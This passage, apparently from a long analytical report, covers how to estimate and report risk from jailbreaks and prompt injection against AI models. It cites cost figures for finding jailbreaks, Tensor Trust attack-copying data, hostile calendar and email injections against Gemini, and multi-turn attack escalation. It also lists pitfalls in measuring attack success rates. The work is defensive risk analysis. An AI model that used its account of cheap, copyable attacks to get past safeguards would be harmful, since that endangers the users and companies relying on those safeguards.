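Attackers can also run out of money, but attacks on some models are too cheap for this to protect them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (July 2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tested random combinations of known techniques and put the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

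Attacker skill made a large difference. Of 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% met the standard on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 expert-guided combinations, 77% met it on Grok and 46% on Gemini. A provider that estimated *p* from the random search would underestimate an expert's *p* by a factor of 12 or more. The test also left out attackers who adapt to the model's responses, so the zero success rates for the other two models are weak evidence that those models are secure.

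### Reuse and the time to fix

An attack that works once may not work every time. In the 2024 random-attempt experiment, successful inputs worked again only about 20% of the time. But an attacker can keep reusing a successful input until somebody fixes the weakness, and other attackers can copy it.

The online game Tensor Trust provides some data on both copying and fixing. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded an imaginary bank account, and tried to break into one another's accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. The models are long out of date, but the players' behaviour is still informative.

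Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, sending them to somebody else within a week. They used only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Most copying happened within a day. In the main analysis, 8.9% of all attacks and 23.2% of successful ones used a text that the player had received before first using it. Companies don't usually attack one another, so the 10% doesn't apply to an office. But the results suggest that once an attack is known to work, the manager should expect people other than its inventor to use it soon.

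Fixes were slower and less complete. The account's owner returned to the game within a week after only 27% of breaches. Of those owners, 32% had changed their defence within an hour of the breach, 62% within a day and 78% within a week. Only 21% of all breaches led to a change within a week. An operator's average time to fix should likewise include unnoticed breaches, which can continue for as long as the attacker likes.

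After a change, the success rate of closely related attacks fell from 52% to 22%. Chen and colleagues compared this with the success rate of the same attacks against other players, which hardly moved, so the changes do seem to have helped, although they didn't stop the attack.

The size of that remainder matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker sends *v* copies a day for *L* days, each copy works with probability *q* until a fix arrives after *T* days, and with probability q′ afterwards. Then

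R = 1 + v × [q × T + q′ × (L − T)].

With ten copies of the attack a day for 30 days and the game's success rates, a fix after a week gives 88 breaches and a fix after one day gives 70. If the fix stopped the attack completely, there would be 37 and 6. In this example, a complete fix after a week therefore allows fewer breaches than a partial one after a day. After fixing a weakness, an engineer should test reworded versions of the attack before recording the weakness as closed.

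### A worked estimate

Suppose the manager expects ten attackers next month, each with two goals. An attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, and each failure has a 5% chance of ending the attacker's efforts, because the company blocks the sender or the attacker gives up. After a first success, the attacker causes one more breach a day until a complete fix arrives a week later. Each breach costs $5,000.

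The race formula gives an S of 3.9%, so the 20 pairs of attacker and goal produce 0.77 successful attacks on average. Each successful attack leads to eight breaches, so the expected number of breaches is 6.2 and their expected cost is about $31,000. These figures include every breach from an attack that first works during the month, even if some happen later. If the 20 pairs are independent, the chance of any breach is 54%. Nearly half of all months would have no successful attack, and the rest would average about 11 breaches.

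All these inputs are invented, and the manager would be unsure of each one. The table shows a low, middle and high value for each input, and how the expected number of breaches changes when that input alone moves from low to high.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the month | 2 | 10 | 50 | 1.2 to 31 |
| Goals per attacker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.1 to 12 |
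| Success probability per attempt | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.6 to 46 |
| Chance that a failure ends the attempts | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.6 to 27 |
| Days until a fix | 1 | 7 | 30 | 1.5 to 24 |
| Harm per breach | $1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | no change |

The success probability changes the estimate most, by a factor of 73, because it has the widest range. The formula is almost equally sensitive to most of the inputs. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the expected breaches, and doubling the success probability nearly doubles them. The manager should therefore start by measuring the least certain input. Six successes in 3,000 independent attempts on the company's own assistant would put the success probability between about 0.07% and 0.44%, a sixfold range instead of a hundredfold one. The number of attackers would then be the largest uncertainty. However, the narrower range would apply only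 to attackers about as skilled as the testers, and the results from the stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker show how much skill can matter.

Using the middle value of every input underestimates the expected number of breaches. If the success probability is equally likely to be 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%, the expected number is the average of 0.6, 6.2 and 46, which is about 18. The middle value alone gives 6.2. The average is higher because the high value raises it far more than the low value lowers it.

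The estimate ranges from 0.004 breaches a month with every input at its low value to about 4,200 with every input at its high value. These extremes are unlikely, because all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each input has a one in ten chance of being below its low value and the same chance of being above its high value, and the inputs vary independently, the manager can be about 80% confident that the breach rate is between roughly 0.2 and 150 a month.

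Even such a wide range can settle some decisions. If the assistant saves the company $1 million a month and a breach costs $5,000, 150 breaches would cost $750,000 and the assistant would still be worth having. If a single leak could ruin a merger, the 54% chance of a breach in the middle case is far too high, and the manager would need good evidence that the inputs are much lower.

### Google's estimate for prompt injection

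Published methods cover parts of this calculation. Google's account of how it estimates prompt injection risk ends with a success rate, without giving an attack volume or an expected number of breaches. The fuller version, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), shows what that rate measures.

The researchers tested hostile calendar entries as well as emails. For each scenario, they reported the share of unseen conversations in which the attack program's best single text worked, and how many queries the program needed to produce it. Producing a highly successful text against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

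This rate measures how well a finished attack works when the attacker sends it to many people, after practising and choosing the best text. It therefore differs from the chance that one attempt by an ordinary attacker works. In the breach estimate, the rate belongs mainly in R. The number of queries helps estimate S, because it shows how much practice an attacker needs.

Shi and colleagues also assume that the assistant always retrieves the hostile text, and that no monitoring or request limit hinders the attacker. These assumptions suit a test of the model alone, but an operator has to include retrieval and any such defences in the estimate. In the calendar scenario, the most effective text worked on Gemini 2.5 in 94.6% of conversations. If an attacker sends such a text to 1,000 employees, 30% of their assistants read it, and a filter misses 5% of the copies they read, the expected number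 of breaches is about 14. It would be 946 if every assistant read the text and there were no filter.

Other parts of the system can change the result just as much. When Gemini 2.5's instructions included a warning not to reveal private information, the 94.6% fell to 6.2%. The researchers note that such a warning could also stop users from sharing their own details when they want to, so some companies could not use it.

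Google's method is strongest where it adapts the attack to the model. When the researchers replayed attacks from Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 worked in up to 53.6% of conversations in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The replayed attacks covered different tools, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the researchers say the replay alone would have misled them about the model's robustness. Both models are now old, so these percentages are unsuitable for a current estimate.

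### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

If a test is too small to produce any successes, the operator has only an upper limit on the success rate, from the rule of three. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of such a test by measuring how close each attempt came to working. Even an input that a model almost always refuses has some small chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call the input's elicitation probability.

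Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include them. The researchers therefore forecast these probabilities with extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, which means that the highest score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

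Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10^6, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10^5. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, a tenfold step in rarity, reduces the exponent from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. Under the Gumbel pattern, each further tenfold step reduces the exponent by a sixth of its current value, to about 4.2 and then 3.5. The worst of 10,000 inputs should work about once in 15,000 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 3,000. Adding up the forecast probabilities of all the inputs gives the expected number of breaches.

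To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models that are now out of date, they used small samples of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

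Some of the other forecasts were much less accurate. Over all the sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. Still, a method that simply fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

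An ordinary operator would also struggle to collect the data. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's internal probabilities. Someone who sees only the model's answers has to send each input many times to estimate a probability. The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 answers per request, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But a probability much below 1% rarely shows up in so few answers, so this trial covered behaviour that was far more common.

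Jones and colleagues evaluated the method on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. They assume that the deployment's inputs resemble the test's, but say that real adversaries may adapt. The method therefore suits a stream of similar inputs from people who don't adapt much, and it can show an operator that a test with no successful attacks was too small.

### From red-team effort to misuse risk

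For the most serious misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, one success might be a catastrophe, and nobody has a record of past breaches to count. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure the attacker's time instead of attempts. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, concerns a hypothetical developer who wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm from novices below a stated threshold.

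The developer pays a red team, people who attack the system to test it, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This gives a curve for each person showing how many requests they got fulfilled in a given time. Closing red teamers' accounts would slow the test down, so the developer leaves them open, tells the red teamer when it would have closed one, and adds the time a real attacker would need to replace it to the time spent. A separate team measures that replacement time.

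If *p* is 0.2% and *d* is 5%, the race formula implies that an attacker needs about 26 accounts on average for one success. If each replacement takes a day, closures add about 25 days. The 5% is an assumption here too, because Clymer and colleagues describe how to measure the burden of account closures but give no measured rate.

The developer then asks experts how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage a success would do, how long attackers are willing to work, and how the chance of success grows with time. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the lengths of time attackers are willing to work. In this model, safeguards delay attackers. Someone who would have had a 10% chance of success after 60 days with an unprotected assistant needs those 60 days plus the time spent getting round the safeguards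 to reach the same chance.

Suppose ten people a year make the attempt, and an unprotected assistant would give each of them that 10% chance after 60 days and no chance before. If all ten would work for 60 days, the expected number of successes is one a year. If safeguards add another 60 days and only two of the ten would work for 120 days, the expected number falls to 0.2. The developer then subtracts the number of successes expected without any assistant. If that is 0.1 a year, the assistant adds 0.1 successes a year.

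Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, though a developer can choose inputs that make them conservative. For example, the model fixes the number of attempts per year, but an easy jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. It also treats attempts as independent, although a jailbreak posted online helps every attacker at once.

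They model the shared jailbreak by simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer who promises to correct the problem within one month has time to spare. The margin exists because the harm in their example takes weeks or months of work. An assistant can forward confidential mail in seconds, so a month would be far too long to leave such a weakness open. The researchers leave fast harms as an open question.

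The safety case is therefore a poor template for the security manager's email assistant, but a good one for harms that need sustained help. It also has the red team continue after release, looking for new jailbreaks online as real attackers would, and give the developer a new estimate before the old one is badly out of date.

### Whether such numbers are falsely precise

Models of misuse across whole countries have the same structure, with even less certain inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It also includes a multiplier for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify may do more harm than one behind a controlled service. The paper describes its inputs for cyberattacks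 as "author-calibrated priors for illustration".

In their model, a cyberattack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so small errors in the estimates for each stage compound. If there are five stages, the attack works 3.1% of the time when each has a 50% chance of success, and 7.8% of the time when each has a 60% chance. Few experts could say with confidence whether 50% or 60% is right, yet the higher figure more than doubles the estimate of harm.

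Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which proposes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, argued that experts may agree on narrow questions, such as whether an attacker could complete one stage of an attack, and still disagree about the total. If the modellers combine the narrow answers in their own way, the result hides that disagreement. The commenter added that attacks could increase sharply if they became profitable, or defenders could spend more as losses grew, and that simply multiplying the estimates accounts for neither effect.

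The modellers acknowledged that treating the inputs as independent was a limitation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the technical report on the nine models, notes another limitation, that its reviewers saw a finished set of baseline figures before giving their own views, which may have drawn them towards those figures.

The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did something close to this for worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. When its respondents assumed that AI able to help build worms was widely available, their median estimate of total expected damage in 2026 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A direct estimate can include effects that a formula omits. But a reader who disagrees with it can't tell whether the experts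 expected more attacks, more successes or more damage from each.

The modellers' main defence is that the assumptions exist whether or not anybody writes them down. They cite WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors and the first to estimate systematically how likely accidents were. Critics attacked its numbers, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that worried regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such faults. Clymer and colleagues argue similarly that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all".

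This argument is convincing up to a point. A manager who approves the email assistant because it blocks 99% of attacks is also making assumptions about how many attackers there will be, how long they will persist and how soon somebody will notice. Writing those assumptions down lets a colleague object that ten attackers a month is too low. But writing down the figure of ten doesn't make it correct, and new kinds of AI attack have no equivalent of the equipment failure records that nuclear engineers had. The manager should therefore report the inputs and the range of 0.2 to 150, not just the estimate of 6.2.

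Sometimes it is best not to give an estimate. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence for one and listed what was missing.

### Limiting what a breach can do

An operator who can't estimate the success rate well can reduce the harm a successful attack causes. Suppose a payment system outside the model caps the assistant's refunds at $1,000 a day. Fraudulent refunds then can't exceed $31,000 a month, whether the success rate is 0.02% or 90%. That limit depends only on the payment system working as intended, not on an estimate of *p*, an assumption about independence or a forecast of how attackers will adapt.

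Such limits can affect other inputs to the estimate too. If the assistant can read only the last 30 days of email, a breach exposes less. Holding messages for an hour before they leave the company gives staff time to cancel them, and capping the number of outgoing messages slows an attacker who has found a working attack. Willison's advice not to deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage follows the same reasoning, as does Rehberger's advice to isolate a coding agent from the rest of the computer.

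In the worked estimate, cutting the harm per breach from $5,000 to $500 reduces the expected cost from about $31,000 to $3,100. Cutting the success probability tenfold has nearly the same effect on the estimate. But the manager can check a spending limit by reading a few settings, whereas confirming a success rate of 0.02% using only the rule of three would take about 15,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful. The test would also have to be repeated whenever the model or the attackers changed.

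This approach doesn't work for some harms. A single message can reveal the terms of a merger, so capping the number of messages doesn't help. Blocking the assistant from reading about the merger would stop it from helping the people working on it. Each limit also makes the assistant less useful, and staff who find a limit too restrictive may ask for an exception or use another tool.

The problem is harder with jailbreaks, because developers can't control what somebody does with an answer. They can restrict dangerous capabilities to users whose identity they have checked, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Clymer and colleagues discuss two ways to keep it out. They consider it an open question how well removing such material from the training data works, and other researchers have managed to undo the second method, erasing the knowledge after training. Clymer and colleagues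 also point out that society can reduce the damage from a successful attack, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to break into. In their risk model, this lowers the damage per success, or the chance that an attacker with a working jailbreak goes on to cause harm. It helps even if the jailbreak came from another company's model.

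## How success rates are reported and which practices mislead

The security manager's estimate depends on other people's published test results, which often leave out what the calculation needs. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and separately looked for public safety figures on ten well-known models. They found single-attempt attack success rates for seven of the ten, but rates within 100 attempts for only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

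Their main table nevertheless gives a 100-attempt score for all ten models. Eight of these scores are the researchers' estimates, but only one is marked as such, and readers have to consult a second table to learn about the other seven. Anyone who copied the main table would therefore be presenting seven estimates as measurements. The researchers themselves rightly warn that the risk from repeated attempts is unknown where only a single-attempt rate is public.

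### One percentage with several possible meanings

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released two models to ChatGPT users and described their safety tests in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A Chinese news report on the document, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna on indirect prompt injection, where the hostile instructions arrive in material the model reads. The news report doesn't give the unit for these scores or the number of attempts.

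The 2.87% figure for Sol is most likely the share of attempts that succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a similar figure, 3.77%, for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls it an average attack success rate.

If this reading is right, an attacker who doesn't learn and makes 15 attempts at each scenario could break anywhere from 2.9% to 35% of scenarios. The figure is 2.9% if all the successes come from a few scenarios in which every attempt works, and 35% (1 − 0.9713^15) if every scenario is equally hard and the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns could break more than 35%. In Anthropic's tests with a different set of attacks, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% for one attempt to 20.0% within 15. A similar rise would put GPT-6 Sol a little under 19%, but only OpenAI's results for each scenario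 could confirm that.

The answer changes again if the score counts scenarios. If attackers broke 2.87% of scenarios within 15 attempts each, the success rate per attempt could be as low as 0.19%, and the manager's 300 emails would lead to about 0.6 expected breaches instead of 8.6. Mistaking a share of scenarios for a share of attempts therefore makes readers expect too many breaches. The opposite mistake makes a persistent attacker look less dangerous, because the share of attempts that succeed can be far below the share of scenarios that attackers eventually break. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by publishing the numbers of successful attempts, total attempts, broken scenarios and total scenarios.

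### From a score to a headline

In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its latest model had "saturated" several indirect prompt injection tests, with more than 97% accuracy. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart, which is a good reason to build a harder test. An accuracy of 97% would still mean nine expected breaches from 300 malicious emails, but a reader could easily take "saturated" to mean that the problem is nearly solved.

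Two articles drew opposite conclusions from the October scores. 鲍 described the models' robustness to prompt injection as close to full marks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, described the shortfall on indirect attacks as the gap through which real attacks arrive, and cited an average cost of $5.89 million per breach alongside it. Cross took the indirect scores from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's document, so they reached readers third-hand. Neither article says how many attacks an agent is likely to face, and without that number the score is no basis for reassurance or alarm. Cross's other examples don't supply the number either, and one of them is a $40 million theft that, as the article acknowledges, involved no AI agent.

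Relative improvements are also easy to misread without the absolute rates. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported six times fewer failures on direct prompt injections for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its best model four months earlier. A sixfold fall could be from 30% to 5%, which leaves 15 expected breaches in 300 attacks, or from 0.3% to 0.05%, which leaves 0.15. TechRepublic reports a rate of about 0.05%, so the second case is probably closer. But that rate covers attacks typed directly into the chat. For an assistant that reads email, the rate that matters is the 3.77% for indirect attacks, which is about 75 times as high.

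### Averages over unlike tasks

An average success rate across several kinds of task can overstate or understate the risk to a particular operator. NeuralTrust, a security company, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on prompt injections that arrive through function calling, where the model runs functions in other software, and 1.000 on those that arrive through connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services. If these scores are the shares of attempts that failed, attackers succeeded 9% of the time through function calling and 0% through connectors. The average is 4.5% if the two kinds of test count equally.

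At that rate, 300 attacks would cause an average of 13.5 breaches. A company whose agent relies on function calling should expect 27, and one whose agent uses only connectors should expect hardly any. The average also depends on how many tests of each kind the developer runs. If nine tests in ten used connectors, the overall score would be 99.1% for the same model. An operator can calculate an average for its own mix of tasks only if the developer publishes the separate rates.

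An average success rate can also depend on which cases it includes. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. Under one judge, the average success rate was 68.3% for the eight methods and 62.1% when the average also included the original requests with no jailbreak applied. Both averages are correct, but only the first measures the jailbreak methods alone.

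### Comparisons between unlike tests

People use attack success rates to decide which of two systems is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this practice using measurement theory, which social scientists use to check whether a number reflects what it is supposed to measure. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are of the same kind and each test estimates its probability accurately. They draw on detailed cases from well-known papers, which show how comparisons go wrong but not how often.

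A 2023 paper reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on Llama 2 13B. The new method drew 392 responses to each request, under 49 model settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The older method got one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the paper's comparison to judging a new drug by its patients' two-year survival and the old drug by three-year survival.

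They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance from practically zero to a small one on others, so repeated attempts succeeded on more requests. The 2023 paper had concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable, but most of the increase came from counting the best of many responses.

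The same problem can make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 attempts per request, but tried the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated them 50 times at a very high temperature, the success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Some of the answers may also have been incoherent, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they repeated plain requests at an ordinary temperature. Still, researchers who test an attack with 50 attempts should give the plain request 50 attempts too.

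Comparing scores from different tests favours the system that faced a weaker attacker or fewer attempts, or had more safeguards. The Decoder observed that GPT-5.6 Sol would let a sizeable number of attacks through over hundreds of attempts, much like Claude Opus 4.5. But the figure for Sol came from OpenAI's own attacks and the figures for Opus 4.5 came from Gray Swan's, so their similarity is poor evidence about which model would better resist a given attacker.

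OpenAI used its attacker, GPT-Red, to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. A low success rate for GPT-Red therefore shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but probably understates the risk from attackers not used in the training. According to 鲍, OpenAI also used the GPT-Red method in the October tests. A separate result from an attacker the developer has never trained against would be more useful to an operator.

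GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Both figures are shares of scenarios rather than attempts, so comparing them requires knowing how many attempts GPT-Red and the testers each made. A program can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few, which helps an attacker even if the individual attacks are no better.

### Static tests reported alone

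A static result covers only a fixed set of attacks, though readers may assume it covers new ones too. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct prompt injection that OpenAI calls Fake Chain-of-Thought, which The Hacker News reports succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. A fixed set assembled before that discovery would not have revealed the weakness, however many attacks it contained. OpenAI puts the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10%, which is a large improvement, but this is only an upper limit, so the true rate could be 9% or 0.1%.

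The error almost always makes the system look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat cites a test by the security company Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate against the now superseded GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Static tests are still an easy way to check whether a new version has reopened an old weakness. Developers should publish them beside a test with an adaptive attacker, as OpenAI does for jailbreaks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has one section for static tests and another for attacks over several turns.

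### Unstated stopping rules

Many testers stop attacking a goal after the first success to save money. This doesn't change the share of goals broken, but it can drastically reduce the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a test has 100 goals and allows up to 100 attempts at each. For half the goals, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the other half are impossible. Without early stopping, 25% of attempts succeed. With early stopping, the easy goals use about 100 attempts in total and the impossible ones use 5,000, so only 50 of about 5,100 attempts succeed, or about 1%.

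If next month's emails are spread evenly over the goals, an operator who applied that 1% to them would underestimate the expected number of breaches by a factor of 25. The tester can avoid this by estimating each goal's success probability from a fixed number of attempts and averaging the results, or can at least state that attempts stopped at the first success.

Deciding when to stop testing can also bias the result. Suppose a system fails on 1% of attempts and the vendor runs tests of 50 attempts each. Each test has a 61% chance of recording no successful attacks. A vendor who repeats the test until no attack succeeds has a 94% chance of getting that result within three tries, without improving the system. Publishing only that test makes the system look safer than it is. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results at all of them,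 so that a developer can't pick a favourable one afterwards.

A judge that wrongly marks a response as a successful attack can also end the attack on that goal too early, as could have happened in the 2024 random-attempt experiment. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, together with the scores that caused the tester to stop.

### How judges' mistakes build up

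Judges make two kinds of mistake: they flag harmless responses and they miss harmful ones. Let *t* be the share of real successes that a judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. If an attempt really succeeds with probability *p*, the judge records a success with probability

t × p + f × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the expected score is 60%. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%, so the expected score is 46%. This also happens in practice. The developers of one attack noticed that Claude 2.1 had a particular way of responding safely that their judges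 often mistook for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models.

If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it records at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − [1 − t × p − f × (1 − p)]^k.

The table applies this to the judge from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 0.1% of failures, and assumes it also misses half of the real successes.

| Attempts | Impossible goal, true rate | Impossible goal, recorded rate | Goal with a 1% chance, true rate | Goal with a 1% chance, recorded rate |
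|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 9.5% | 63% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 63% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when *p* is f/(1 − t + f), which is about 0.2% here. The judge overstates the success rate for goals below that value, such as the impossible goal, and understates it for goals above it, such as the easier one. Many goals are very hard to achieve against a robust model, so in a long test false alarms can account for most of its recorded failures.

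The 63% is also the worst case for a judge with this error rate. If the judge's mistakes are concentrated on one kind of response that appears for only a few goals, it may wrongly record far fewer impossible goals as broken, as few as 0.1%. A developer can find out which case applies by checking the flagged responses for each goal. If a second check wrongly confirms only 5% of the false alarms, the share of impossible goals recorded as broken within 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 5%.

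Somebody also has to check a sample of the unflagged responses for missed successes, and that sample may need to be large. If one unflagged response in 1,000 is really a success, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 74% chance of finding none.

In principle, readers can correct a published single-attempt success rate by subtracting the judge's false alarm rate, *f*, and dividing by *t* − *f*, where *t* is the share of successes the judge catches. At low success rates, though, a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If a test records a 1% success rate and the judge catches 90% of successes, the true rate is 0.56% if the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of failures, but only 0.11% if it wrongly flags 0.9%. Developers measuring a robust system therefore need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. By the rule of three, showing that it is no more than 0.1% takes about 3,000 known failures,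 none of them wrongly flagged.

Choosing a judge with a strict reputation doesn't solve the problem, because which judge is stricter depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that translates requests into languages for which there is little training data. It scored 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under another. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. But for a method based on fictional scenarios, the judge that gave the 2.7% recorded a success rate of 37.3%, while a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, recorded no successes. The researchers had not checked any of the judges against independent human labels, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which one was right.

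### Attacks that work only some of the time

Monteuuis and colleagues worry that an attack can count as successful because it worked once by luck. They describe a prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts, although the jailbreak method that produced it had a published success rate of 80%. In their tests of four attacks on five open models, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when ten verdicts had to agree.

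They conclude that published rates are inflated. Whether that holds for an operator depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants one harmful answer from a chatbot can use a prompt that works half the time, since it takes two tries on average. Counting only prompts that succeed ten times in a row would seriously understate that risk. When an attack is emailed to 1,000 inboxes, reliability matters much more, because it determines how many inboxes leak. Developers should therefore report how often attackers achieve a goal at all and, separately, how often a successful attack works again.

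The drop in the main experiment also came from the judges. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict each time, the success rate was the same whether they used one verdict or ten. The drop of 12 to 24 points therefore measures how often a judge's assessment varied between verdicts, and doesn't show how often the attacks would have failed if they were run again.

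Counting an attack as successful only when the judge's verdicts are unanimous also discards real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, ten verdicts will all be right only 35% of the time. A majority of nine verdicts would be right 99.9% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero is cheaper, but the judge may then give the same wrong verdict every time. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical output from commercial models. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two Claude models 20 harmless questions ten times each at that setting, and the answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

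### Zeros and rates without a margin of error

A score of 1.000, like the one for connectors, does not prove that no attack works. Rounding alone could hide a success rate of up to 0.05%, or five breaches in 10,000 attacks, and the margin of error from limited testing is usually far larger. If no attack succeeded in 100 independent tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3%. Operators can learn very little from a reported success rate of zero without the number of tests, and readers nearly always err by taking it too literally.

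Small tests can also make two equally weak systems look different. Suppose attackers achieve none of 50 goals against one system and two of 50 against another. If the systems were equally weak, both successes would fall on the same system about half the time. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used a margin of error or a statistical test to compare results.

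A margin of error can also mislead if it is based on the wrong count. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate theirs from 5,000 results, five runs of each of 1,000 harmful prompts, but elsewhere they describe an evaluation set of ten prompts. A success rate of 80% would have a margin of about one percentage point either way with 5,000 independent results, but with ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even with 1,000 prompts, five runs of one prompt are not five independent results, so the margin should be based on the number of separate goals or attacks.

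### What the developers disclose

When VentureBeat compared three leading developers' disclosures about prompt injection in early 2026, only Anthropic had published results for repeated attempts or results both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's disclosures have since improved, as the table shows.

| Developer | Results for several numbers of attempts | Results with and without safeguards | Date of evidence |
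|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for prompt injection | Yes | September 2026 |
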